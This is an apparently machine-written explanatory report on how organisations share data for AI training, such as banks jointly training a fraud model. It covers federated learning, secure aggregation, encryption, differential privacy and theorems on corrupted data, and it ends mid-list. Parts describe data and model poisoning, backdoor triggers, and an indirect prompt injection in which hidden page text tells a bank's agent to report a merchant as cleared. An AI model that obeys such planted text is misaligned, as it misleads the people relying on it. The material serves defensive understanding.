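# Sharing data between organisations for AI: secure exchange and the poisoning of training data

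## How organisations share data for AI and where attackers can enter

Data sharing for artificial intelligence is any arrangement in which one organisation's data affect how another organisation's model behaves. Hospitals share scans, banks share payment records, and almost everyone who builds a language model uses text that strangers wrote. Organisations usually share data because a single organisation seldom has enough examples of the rare things it most wants to detect, such as an uncommon disease or a new kind of fraud.

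When organisations share data for AI, the data may leak to people who should not see it, or someone may plant false data to make the model go wrong. Protections against leakage do little against planted data, and some make it harder to spot.

### Five banks and one fraud model

Suppose five banks want one model to score payments for fraud, but each knows only the tricks that criminals have tried on its own customers. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated a situation like this in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*. The team came from the chip maker NVIDIA, three large banks and a security company. They generated 200,000 artificial payments for each of the five banks, of which 0.5 to 0.6% were fraudulent. They included four kinds of fraud, such as payments made far from where the customer should be and large sums leaving accounts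 only minutes or hours old. No bank's training data contained all four kinds.

Fraud is so rare here that a model approving every payment is right more than 99% of the time, which makes accuracy a useless score. Roth and colleagues instead used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of frauds that the model flags). Models that banks trained alone averaged 0.643. A model trained on everyone's pooled records reached 0.925, and one trained by federated learning, in which the records stay at each bank, reached 0.903. Most of the gain came from types of fraud missing from a bank's own training data, on which the shared model scored above 0.94.

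Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported a similar trial with 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions. Its federated model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Neither trial used real payments, so it is still unclear how much federated training would help in practice. Roth and colleagues assumed that all five banks were honest and did not test the effect of a manipulated contribution.

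### What leaves the owner, and whom the owner must trust

The oldest method is to hand over a copy of the data. The five banks could send their records to one of the banks, or to a vendor, which then trains the model. Because the full records leave the owners' systems, the owners must trust the recipient's staff and security, and trust it not to misuse the data, for as long as the copy exists. An underrated advantage is that the recipient can look at the data and ask about anything odd.

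A data space is a set of shared rules and software through which organisations exchange data while each keeps its own store. It is more selective because a bank releases only particular datasets to particular members, usually with a usage policy that states in machine-readable terms what the recipient may do. The released data still leave the bank, so it has to trust the recipient to keep to the terms and trust whoever decides which organisations may join.

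Joint computation on hidden data removes much of that dependence on the recipient. In secure multi-party computation, cryptography lets the banks compute an agreed result without showing each other their inputs. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers. A trusted execution environment does the work inside a protected area of a processor. Each bank's records leave it only in encrypted or split-up form. Depending on the method, the banks still have to trust the mathematics, the key holders, the chip maker, or certain parties not to collude. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that cryptographers have known for decades how to compute any function securely, even among malicious parties, but that the general methods are often too slow to use. The recipients get the result unencrypted, and it can itself reveal something about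 the inputs. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) recommends combining such tools to offset their individual limits, and warns that they are "not silver bullets".

In federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own data and shares only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) distinguish the cross-silo version, which is for organisations and usually has fewer than a hundred participants, from the version for phones and other devices, which can have millions. The five banks would use the cross-silo version. They must trust one another and whoever combines the updates.

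Organisations also use public datasets and models. A bank that downloads a ready-made language model shares none of its own data, but it depends on people it has never met. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, notes that a public dataset is often just a list of labels and links to files on other people's servers. Someone who buys a lapsed web domain on that list can change what later users download. Organisations also take in more than datasets from outside. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) lists seven components, including testing data, model weights and the software interfaces through which data flow in and out, and each can have its own supplier.

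The newest route opens after training. An AI agent is software that repeatedly prompts a language model, runs the tools that the model selects and feeds the results back to it. Many agents use retrieval, which means they fetch documents or datasets while answering. A bank's fraud investigators might have an agent that looks up merchants on the web and in a supplier's database. Its queries leave the bank and may reveal whom the bank suspects. The bank also depends on everyone who can write to the sources that the agent reads, and that group can change from hour to hour.

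### One round of federated learning

A model of this kind is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as $w$. A loss function $F(w)$ measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. Training computes the gradient $\nabla F(w)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The parameters start as random numbers, and repeating this step many times adjusts them until the model can detect fraud.

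*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) showed how to spread model training over many data owners. Its method, federated averaging, was designed with phones in mind but can also be used by banks.

1. The coordinator sends the current parameters $w_t$ to every bank.
2. Each bank $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains for a while on its own $n_k$ payments, arriving at parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
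3. Each bank returns these parameters or, equivalently, its update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The coordinator takes an average in which each bank counts in proportion to its data, and the next round begins from there:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of banks and $n$ is the total number of payments. The common starting point in step 1 matters. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad result if they had started from different random numbers, but if they had started from the same ones, the average did better on the full dataset than either network alone. In the five-bank experiment, Roth and colleagues ran 20 rounds, and performance had mostly settled after three to five.

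The formula in step 4 is an aggregation rule, which combines many updates into one. If five banks of equal size return 0.52, 0.54, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56 for a single parameter, the average is 0.53. If the last bank sends 2.56 instead, the average rises to 0.93, far from any value the other four sent. Plain averaging sets no limit on how far one participant can move the result. The coordinator also can't check an update against the payments behind it, because the system is designed to keep those payments hidden.

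Updates also leak information about the data used to compute them. McMahan and colleagues noted that, for a simple text model that counts words, the non-zero entries of a gradient can show exactly which words a user typed. They accepted that participants must still trust the server to some extent. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* states that the basic method offers no formal guarantee of privacy. Designers therefore often add secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, or differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result.

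### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that nobody learns more about the data than its owners agreed to reveal, and integrity means that nobody corrupts the model. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) distinguish attacks by direction, with harm flowing from data to model in a poisoning attack and information flowing from model to data in an extraction attack. The two kinds of attack can interact, and Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning a model made it easier to find out whose records had trained it. Vassilev and colleagues add a third goal, availability, which attackers violate by making a system unusable. When poisoned data cause the breakdown, they do so by corrupting the model, so it is simplest to count such cases as failures of integrity.

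A measure that serves one goal is easily mistaken for one that serves both. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a file, and access controls keep them from sending one, but neither helps when an authorised bank uploads a correctly encrypted file full of wrong labels. Sherman lists poisoned training data among the risks that these standard controls do not adequately address. Even specialists can confuse the two goals. Roth and colleagues assume that the banks are honest and suggest secure aggregation as a way to deal with that assumption in later work. Secure aggregation alone cannot do so, because it protects the banks from a prying coordinator by hiding the individual updates in which a manipulation might have shown.

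### Where the attackers stand

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* sorts attackers by what they can access (a participant's machine, the server or the trained models) and by whether they only observe or also interfere. Four positions matter most for the five banks.

A dishonest participant receives the shared model in every round and controls both its own data and the update it sends. The attacker could be a single employee with access to the training system, acting without the bank's involvement. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on joint training between organisations, and all of them described projects that rest on legal contracts. Kuo and colleagues note that a contract gives the partners a way to retaliate but adds no defence against an attack. It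 should deter a bank with a reputation to lose, but will do much less to deter an employee who expects never to be caught.

The curious coordinator follows the protocol but reads everything it receives, which, without further protection, includes every update from every bank. Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues came across had a single trusted coordinator, typically the leading member of the consortium, which handled contracts and monitoring as well as averaging the updates. A coordinator willing to break the protocol could simply replace the model.

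An outside data supplier takes no part in the protocol. It might sell the banks location data or lists of suspicious accounts, and its errors or lies enter before any cryptography begins. Fraudsters also supply data, without a contract, when they make payments that the banks correctly record as training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention a similar case in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter.

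An attacker who steals a participant's credentials can do whatever that participant could do. In the software that Roth and colleagues used, an administrator issues each site a signed "startup kit" with the certificates and passwords it needs to join. Someone who copied a bank's kit and could reach the server would appear to be that bank. One of the five updates could then come from a criminal even if all five banks were honest.

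### Poisoning, backdoors and hidden instructions

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model trained on them misbehaves. An insider at one bank might relabel certain frauds as legitimate payments. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, rather than the number of records. If the insider corrupts 1,000 payments, the rate is 0.5% of the bank's 200,000 records but only 0.1% of the million that the five banks hold together.

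In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update into joint training, like the 2.56 in the toy case, instead of altering the training data. A participant who can do this is at least as dangerous as one who can only alter records, because they can directly send any update that bad records would produce. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include suppliers tampering with a finished model before passing it on.

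Attacks by either route can degrade the model across the board, which operators usually notice because its ordinary performance scores fall, or change the answer for only a few chosen cases. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work by Gu and others in 2017, who added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels; the classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's category. In the fraud model, the trigger could be an unusual combination of amount and account type that makes a payment pass as legitimate. Researchers measure such an attack by its success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A test set without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor, so the five banks could all check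 the shared model on their own payments, find excellent scores and put it into service.

Hiding instructions in text is a different attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, although people often call it poisoning too. A language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel, so it may follow a command buried in a web page as if the user had typed it. For example, the investigators' agent might open a merchant's page that contains an instruction, in invisible text, to report the merchant as cleared. This attack does not change the model's parameters. Removing the page removes the source of the attack, whereas a poisoned model remains faulty after the bad data are removed.

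In one borderline case, an attacker plants a document that contains falsehoods but no commands in the collection that an agent searches. Vassilev and colleagues also classify this as prompt injection, but it needs a different defence, because a filter that looks for commands will not detect false statements.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof of security covers every attacker who fits its assumptions, including attackers nobody has thought of, but no others. Cryptography has many such proofs. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so engineers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work.

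Laboratory experiments can establish cause and effect because the researcher controls the conditions, but this control also limits how well the results apply outside the laboratory. Roth and colleagues wrote the rules for their frauds, whereas real criminals adapt. A defence that stops five known attacks in an experiment is still untested against any others.

Audits of live systems examine real datasets and hardware. They can show that a system was vulnerable on the day of the audit, but usually not whether anyone exploited the weakness. Reports from working exchanges show that an arrangement ran, though their writers tend to have a stake in its success. Swift's announcement, for example, gives the ratio between its two models but omits the detection rates behind it. Incident reports prove that someone attempted an attack, but they undercount attacks because a backdoor that nobody notices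 is never reported.

Kuo and colleagues compared what practitioners told them in interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo learning. The papers concentrate on technical matters such as communication costs, while the practitioners talked about awareness, legal requirements and trust between partners. Interviews with 21 volunteers cannot show how often anyone poisons a shared model, but they are good evidence that the projects now running rely on their members to behave.

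## What cryptographic and statistical proofs guarantee about secrecy

Three banks want to know how many cases of a new card fraud they have seen in total, without showing each other their own figures. Bank 1 has seen 12, bank 2 has seen 7 and bank 3 has seen 20. If they all trusted the same accountant, each could tell the accountant its number and hear back the total, 39. Secure multi-party computation replaces the accountant with a protocol. A security proof shows that the banks learn no more from the protocol than they would have learned from the accountant.

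This guarantee doesn't cover what the total reveals. Bank 1 can subtract its own 12 and conclude that the other two have seen 27 cases between them. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the banks told the accountant the truth.

### Splitting a number into shares

The basic tool is secret sharing. The arithmetic here is modulo 100, so only the last two digits of a sum count, and a negative result has 100 added to it. To split its secret number, 12, bank 1 picks two random numbers, 57 and 80, and then chooses 75 as the third because 57 + 80 + 75 = 212, which ends in 12. It keeps the 57 and gives the 80 to bank 2 and the 75 to bank 3. Someone who holds two of these shares knows nothing about the 12, since the missing share could be anything from 0 to 99. The other banks split their numbers in the same way.

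| | Held by bank 1 | Held by bank 2 | Held by bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 12 | 57 | 80 | 75 |
| Shares of 7 | 33 | 91 | 83 |
| Shares of 20 | 64 | 5 | 51 |
| Column total | 54 | 76 | 9 |

Each bank announces only its column total, and 54 + 76 + 9 = 139, which gives 39.

Multiplication is harder, because no bank can multiply its own shares and get a share of the product. The usual method relies on shares prepared in advance. Suppose the banks hold shares of 12 and of 3 and want shares of the product. They have already prepared shares of a random number, say 57, and of 3 × 57, which is 71 modulo 100. They now reveal the difference 12 − 57, which is 55 modulo 100. This gives away nothing about the 12, because the 57 is random and secret. The product is 71 + 3 × 55 = 236, or 36 modulo 100, and because the 55 is public, each bank can work out its own share of the product without exchanging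 any more messages. Additions and multiplications together are enough to build any computation. But the banks have to exchange messages for the multiplications, and a neural network needs billions of multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built Themis, an open-source system for running a language model on encrypted text, name this traffic and the need to assume that certain parties do not collude as the main drawbacks of running language models by multi-party computation.

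When a secret is shared by simple addition, losing one share loses the secret. Shamir's scheme lets the owner set a threshold $t$, so that any $t$ shares recover the secret and $t-1$ shares reveal nothing. For a threshold of two, the owner draws a random straight line whose height at position 0 is the secret and hands out other points on it. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime, say 101. With a secret of 12 and a slope of 30, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 42, 72 and 1. Any two of these points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret, because a line can be drawn through it to any height at position 0. Higher thresholds use curves of higher degree.

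### Adding up updates behind masks

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) classes secure aggregation as a form of multi-party computation. General secret sharing could produce the sum of the model updates, but each share is as long as the whole update, which may contain millions of numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) sets out a more efficient protocol, which masks the updates with values that cancel out when the updates are summed.

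Each pair of banks agrees on a random mask: 31 for banks 1 and 2, 58 for banks 1 and 3, and 44 for banks 2 and 3. In each pair the lower-numbered bank adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

- Bank 1 sends 12 + 31 + 58 = 101, which becomes 1.
- Bank 2 sends 7 − 31 + 44 = 20.
- Bank 3 sends 20 − 58 − 44 = −82, which becomes 18.

The coordinator adds 1, 20 and 18 and gets 39. Each mask has gone in once with a plus and once with a minus.

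Cryptographers use an argument called simulation to show that the coordinator has learned only the 39. They describe a program, the simulator, that receives only what the coordinator is entitled to know and must produce fake messages indistinguishable from the real ones. Given 39, the simulator picks two numbers at random, perhaps 1 and 20, and computes the third, 18, so that the total is 39. The real messages have exactly the same distribution as the fake ones, so they contain no information about the separate inputs beyond their sum.

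In real training, each parameter of the update needs its own mask. Exchanging that many random numbers would mean sending a lot of data, so each pair agrees on a short seed and both sides expand it with the same pseudorandom generator. The secrecy is then no longer absolute, because it depends on the assumption that nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which the pairs use to create their seeds. A large quantum computer could solve it, so a coordinator that had stored the messages could unmask them years later. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, with 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit numbers each, a participant transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

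### When a bank drops out

Suppose bank 3 agrees on its masks and then crashes before sending anything. The coordinator adds the other two banks' masked values and gets 1 + 20 = 21, but their true total is 19. The extra 2 comes from the masks that bank 3 should have cancelled, since 58 + 44 = 102, which is 2 modulo 100.

The remaining banks could report the seeds they shared with bank 3, but one of them might crash while doing so and leave more masks uncancelled. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every participant therefore distributes Shamir shares of its secret key at the start. If a participant drops out, enough of the others can rebuild its key, and the coordinator then recomputes the leftover masks and subtracts them.

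This repair creates a new weakness. If bank 3 was only slow, its 18 arrives after the coordinator has recovered its masks, and 18 + 58 + 44 = 120 reveals its 20. A dishonest coordinator could get the same result by pretending that the 18 never came. So each participant adds a further private mask and distributes shares of that too. If bank 3's private mask is 65, it sends 83, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 85, from which the coordinator can't recover the 20 without the 65. For each participant, the coordinator must ask the survivors either for shares of the key, if it declares that participant gone, or for shares of the private mask, if it declares that participant present, and honest survivors never hand over both for the same participant.

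Recovering from dropouts takes a lot of computation, because the coordinator has to recompute the masks between each missing participant and every remaining one. With 500 participants and 100,000 numbers each, the prototype's server needed 2 seconds when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a scheme that adapts its messages to the dropouts that actually occur, whereas earlier theory planned for the worst combination of dropouts.

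Much of this machinery exists because phones lose their connections. *FederBoost* (2020), a protocol for training decision trees jointly, assumes that large organisations do not drop out in the middle of a round, so it uses a simpler form of secure aggregation. That seems reasonable for five banks, though one crashed server would then ruin the round for everyone. In small groups, dropouts also create a problem that no protocol can fix. Once bank 3 has dropped out, the coordinator announces a total of 19, and bank 1 can subtract its own 12 to learn that bank 2 has seen exactly 7 cases.

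### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption is suitable when one party has the data and another has the computer. The data owner sends encrypted numbers, and only the data owner can decrypt the answer.

A toy version of homomorphic encryption adds a secret key to each number modulo 100. With keys 31 and 58, the numbers 12 and 7 become 43 and 65. Anyone can add these modulo 100 to get 8, and the owner, who knows that the keys sum to 89, subtracts 89 to get 19, the sum of the original numbers. This version can only add and needs a fresh key for every number, while fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply and use the same key throughout.

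Most recent work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs a long list of numbers into each encrypted object and computes on them all at once, with small rounding errors. Every multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance, which a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping renews when it runs out. CKKS cannot directly compute exponentials or divisions, which language models use constantly, so programmers approximate them with polynomials over an expected range of inputs. Fan and colleagues found that these ranges were broadly stable across two collections of text, but they added safety margins and checks because an unusual input could still fall outside the range.

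The time needed to run language models on encrypted data has fallen quickly. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, over 128 encrypted tokens (pieces of words) in 366 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds for a similar job on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. It ran BERT-Base, a much smaller model often used to classify text, in 15 seconds on one processor and just under 5 on eight. On an older processor, the A100, its BERT run took 24.6 seconds, while the underlying method's designers had reported 602 seconds.

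Those times cover reading a text. Writing one is far slower because the model must process each word it produces before choosing the next. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) kept the whole loop on the server, so the client could go offline after sending its prompt. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds on one H100, and each new token took another 544 seconds. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take more than 16 hours. A hospital could use a small model on someone else's computer to sort encrypted notes, if it can wait some seconds for each, but an encrypted conversation with a capable model is not yet practical.

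Joint training is easier to do under encryption, because averaging updates takes little more than addition. Screening the updates is harder. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRoVEFL* that rules for rejecting suspicious updates depend on sorting and comparing, which take a lot of computation under encryption. In their design, each participant multiplies its encrypted update by a jointly generated random number. Several servers compute on these scaled values and decrypt only the scaled results, which they can then compare quickly. The updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest.

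### Finding shared customers

Before two banks can combine their data about the same people, they have to find out which customers they share. Exchanging lists of hashed phone numbers is a poor way to do this. A hash is a fixed-length code that anyone can compute from a phone number, so the receiving bank can hash every possible number and recover the ones on the list by matching the codes.

Private set intersection closes this gap with a secret key. The sending bank holds a key $k$ for a function $F$ whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The receiving bank runs a protocol with the sender to obtain $F(k, y)$ for each of its own customers $y$. The receiver doesn't learn the key or any other values of $F$, and the sender doesn't learn the customers' names. The sender then transmits $F(k, x)$ for each of its customers $x$, in shuffled order. Values that appear in both sets identify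 shared customers, and the rest look random to the receiver.

Private set intersection is the least demanding of the strong tools. The two-party protocol in *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) handled about a million entries on each side in under a second on a laptop over a simulated local network, and in 3.1 to 3.8 seconds over a 100-megabit connection. The parties exchanged between 26 and 36 megabytes. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to larger groups. Four parties with a million entries each needed about 2.3 seconds if everyone followed the rules, and about 5 seconds with protection against parties that did not. Fifteen parties needed up to 6 seconds without that protection and up to 13 seconds with it. These times leave out some preparatory work, and the proof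 assumes that the designated sender and receiver do not collude.

The receiver learns the names of the shared customers, which may already be too much. Some variants reveal only how many shared customers there are, or a total such as the sum of their purchases. In *Faster Than Ever*, the counting version took 3.4 seconds for a million entries on a local network and about 20 seconds at 100 megabits per second. The proofs for both the counting and summing versions apply only when the parties follow the protocol.

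### Limiting what a result reveals

All the tools described so far protect the inputs but deliver an exact result, which can itself reveal an input. Suppose the banks publish a total of 39 victims, one customer asks them to delete her record, and the next day they publish 38. Anyone who knew about her request now knows that she was a victim. Experiments have recovered far more than this from shared updates. Differential privacy addresses the problem by making the result slightly random.

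Let $M$ be a procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something, with some randomness involved. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In words, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Suppose $\delta = 0$ and an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a certain person is in the data. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, nothing that $M$ publishes can raise the observer's confidence above 52.5%. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 73%, and if $\varepsilon = 5$, it is above 99%, which is hardly any protection. The allowance $\delta$ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full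 with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.000001$, but with a million payments it would expose one on average.

For a count the method is simple. One record changes a count by at most 1, so it suffices to add random noise $z$ drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density is $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$. Compare how likely a published value $y$ is when the true count is 39 and when it is 38:

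$$\frac{p(y \mid 39)}{p(y \mid 38)} = e^{\varepsilon(|y-38| - |y-39|)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The inequality holds because the distances from $y$ to 38 and to 39 differ by at most 1. It also holds with the two counts swapped, so the noisy count satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$.

The average error is $1/\varepsilon$, and 95% of the time the error stays below about $3/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the banks would publish a number that is usually between 36 and 42. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the usual range is 9 to 69, which is too wide to be of much use. The same noise on a count of 39,000 would be an error of less than 0.1%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many records share the pattern of interest. This is a problem for fraud and rare diseases, where organisations most need one another's data.

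During training, one record could change a model update by any amount, so the trainer first clips each record's contribution to a fixed maximum and then adds noise in proportion to that maximum. The noise is usually Gaussian, which requires a positive $\delta$ because the probability ratio has no upper limit far out in the tails. Privacy losses also add up over repeated releases. Twenty rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each guarantee only $\varepsilon = 10$ by simple addition, although finer accounting gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ in exchange for a larger $\delta$. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, list this weakening over rounds among the method's limits, along with reduced accuracy and its inability to stop manipulation by itself.

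The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a record is a single payment, the guarantee for a customer with 300 payments is 300 times weaker. If a record is a whole bank, the noise has to hide about a fifth of a five-bank average, which would leave little useful information. Customers can learn little from a reported $\varepsilon$ unless the banks also say whose data it covers.

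### Banks that pry and banks that cheat

Proofs about protocols assume one of two kinds of attacker. Weaker proofs assume a semi-honest attacker, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data, as the curious coordinator does. Stronger proofs assume a malicious attacker, which may send anything, stop at any point and coordinate with other attackers.

In secure aggregation, a cheating coordinator could invent participants and collect the key shares that a real bank meant for its partners. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having a trusted third party register everyone's signing keys. The coordinator could also tell some banks that one bank had dropped out and tell others that it was still there, and so obtain both kinds of share for that bank. To prevent this, each bank signs the list of remaining banks it was given and continues only if at least $t$ banks have signed the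 same list. With five banks and $t = 3$, two conflicting lists would need six signatures, but honest banks sign only once. If one bank colludes with the coordinator and signs both lists, six signatures are available, so the threshold has to be four.

In private set intersection, the receiver can deviate in a different way, by trying to pack more names into its encoded message than the agreed maximum and so test more people than it should. Ling and colleagues counter this by having the sender choose a fresh random value, so that the receiver cannot prepare the extra names in advance. The stronger protection adds little time to their two-party protocol, which takes 0.76 seconds instead of 0.74 for a million entries, so there is little reason to use the weaker version.

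Work on encrypted language models still normally makes the weaker assumption that the server follows the protocol. Fan and colleagues assume this, so their guarantee does not cover a server that secretly runs a cheaper model or returns an encrypted wrong answer, even though that server still could not read the prompt.

Being "secure against malicious parties" also guarantees less than the phrase suggests. Bonawitz and colleagues say that their stronger proof covers only the privacy of honest participants' inputs. A malicious participant can still corrupt the sum or make the whole run fail.

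### A false number in a secure protocol

Suppose bank 3 in the three-bank example claims 70 cases instead of 20 but follows every other step correctly. It sends 70 − 58 − 44 = −32, which becomes 68. The coordinator adds 1, 20 and 68 and announces 89. The 68 looks exactly as random as the 18 that bank 3 sent when it reported honestly, and every mask still cancels.

A stronger proof would not stop a bank from lying about its number, because the lie breaks no rule. A secure protocol is as good as the trusted accountant, who also has to take each bank's word for its number. The formal definitions make this explicit. In the specification that Ling and colleagues use to prove their multi-party protocol secure against malicious parties, a corrupted party may submit any set it likes up to a size limit, and the proof shows that it can do nothing worse.

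A participant can also use false inputs to spy. Suppose two banks agree on a limit of a million names for a set intersection, and the receiving bank has only 200,000 customers. It can add the names of 800,000 strangers and find out which of them bank with its partner. The protocol reveals only the intersection, as promised, but the partner never meant to disclose which of those strangers are its customers.

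In joint training, a participant can submit a false update, which secure aggregation hides along with the honest ones. *SAFELearning* (2021) tries to make backdoors detectable despite this. Differential privacy does not solve the problem. It limits the influence of a single record, but the limit for a bank that controls 200,000 records is 200,000 times as large, and a bank that writes its own update can skip the clipping that the limit depends on. Some systems require the coordinator to prove that it added the updates correctly, but Kasyap and colleagues note that these systems assume the updates themselves are legitimate.

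Bonawitz and colleagues knew about the problem in 2017. They expected to notice grossly malformed results and repeat the round with other participants, which is easier with thousands of phones than with five banks. They worried more about a participant that sends, say, double its real values. A participant could attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden input lies within an agreed range, but at the time even one such proof would have taken more computing resources than the rest of the protocol. Later systems have made these checks efficient enough to build in. If the three banks had agreed that no entry may exceed 50, such a check would reject the 70, but it would still accept 49 from a bank that had seen 20 cases.

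## What theorems say about learning from corrupted data

A bank that reports 49 fraud cases when it has seen 20 can pass every check described so far, so anyone who trains a shared model has to expect some false data. Several theorems establish how much false data a learning method can tolerate. They usually assume a powerful attacker, and their assumptions about the honest participants are often unrealistic.

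### A limit for every learning method

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a learner that receives labelled examples one at a time. With a fixed probability, an adversary replaces each example with anything it likes. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct answers and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that the learner can guarantee an error below $e$ only if this probability is below $e/(1+e)$. For an error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%, however much data or computing power the learner has.

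The proof constructs two situations that give the learner identical data. Suppose that in world A, gift-card purchases are fraudulent and make up 5% of all frauds, while hotel deposits are legitimate. In world B, the two are swapped. A bank collects 1,000 genuine frauds. In world A, these are 950 ordinary frauds and 50 gift-card purchases, and the attacker adds 50 hotel deposits labelled as fraud. In world B, they are 950 ordinary frauds and 50 hotel deposits, and the attacker adds 50 gift-card purchases labelled as fraud. Either way, the bank ends up with the same 1,050 records, of which the attacker supplied 4.8%. If the attacker does the same to the legitimate payments, the bank cannot tell from the data which world it is in, and any model it trains will misclassify at least 5% of the frauds or at least 5% of the legitimate payments in one of the two worlds.

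Random mistakes in training data do much less harm than deliberate ones, because an attacker can make all the false records support the same wrong conclusion. If labels are flipped at random, learners can cope with any error rate below 50% on many problems, as Kearns and Li note from earlier work.

The limit applies to methods that must work for every distribution of data, so a method designed with more knowledge of its data may do better. Kearns and Li showed that picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works if the corrupted share is below $e/4$, though finding that rule can take impractically long. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the corrupted share approaches $e/(1+e)$. One term in its formula for that number quadruples each time the gap between the corrupted share and $e/(1+e)$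 halves.

In this model chance decides which examples the adversary may replace, whereas an insider at a bank can pick exactly the records that matter. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this choice gives the insider essentially no advantage against methods that run in reasonable time and must work for every distribution. Against methods designed for one known distribution, the advantage can be arbitrarily large, given a standard cryptographic assumption. It is at most a factor of two if the method ignores pairs of identical examples with opposite labels. The cases with a large advantage are built from cryptographic functions, so it is unclear whether payment data ever behave that way.

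The error in all these results is an average. Kearns and Li count errors on positive and negative examples separately, so a model that approves every payment would fail their test. But they point out that a learner may ignore very unlikely examples because these contribute almost nothing to the error. A backdoor that affects one payment in 100,000 adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the average error on all payments, so staying below the limit gives no protection against backdoors.

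### Replacing the average

In joint training, an attacker can send a false update instead of false records. Researchers call such a participant Byzantine, meaning that it may behave in any way. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one Byzantine participant. Suppose four banks send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for one parameter. A fifth bank that knows these values can make the average −1 by sending −9.

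Other aggregation rules limit this power. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops an agreed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than an agreed maximum, without changing its direction, then averages as usual.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule for training with $n$ participants, of whom up to $f$ are attackers. Krum treats each participant's update as a point in space and selects one that has close neighbours.

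1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
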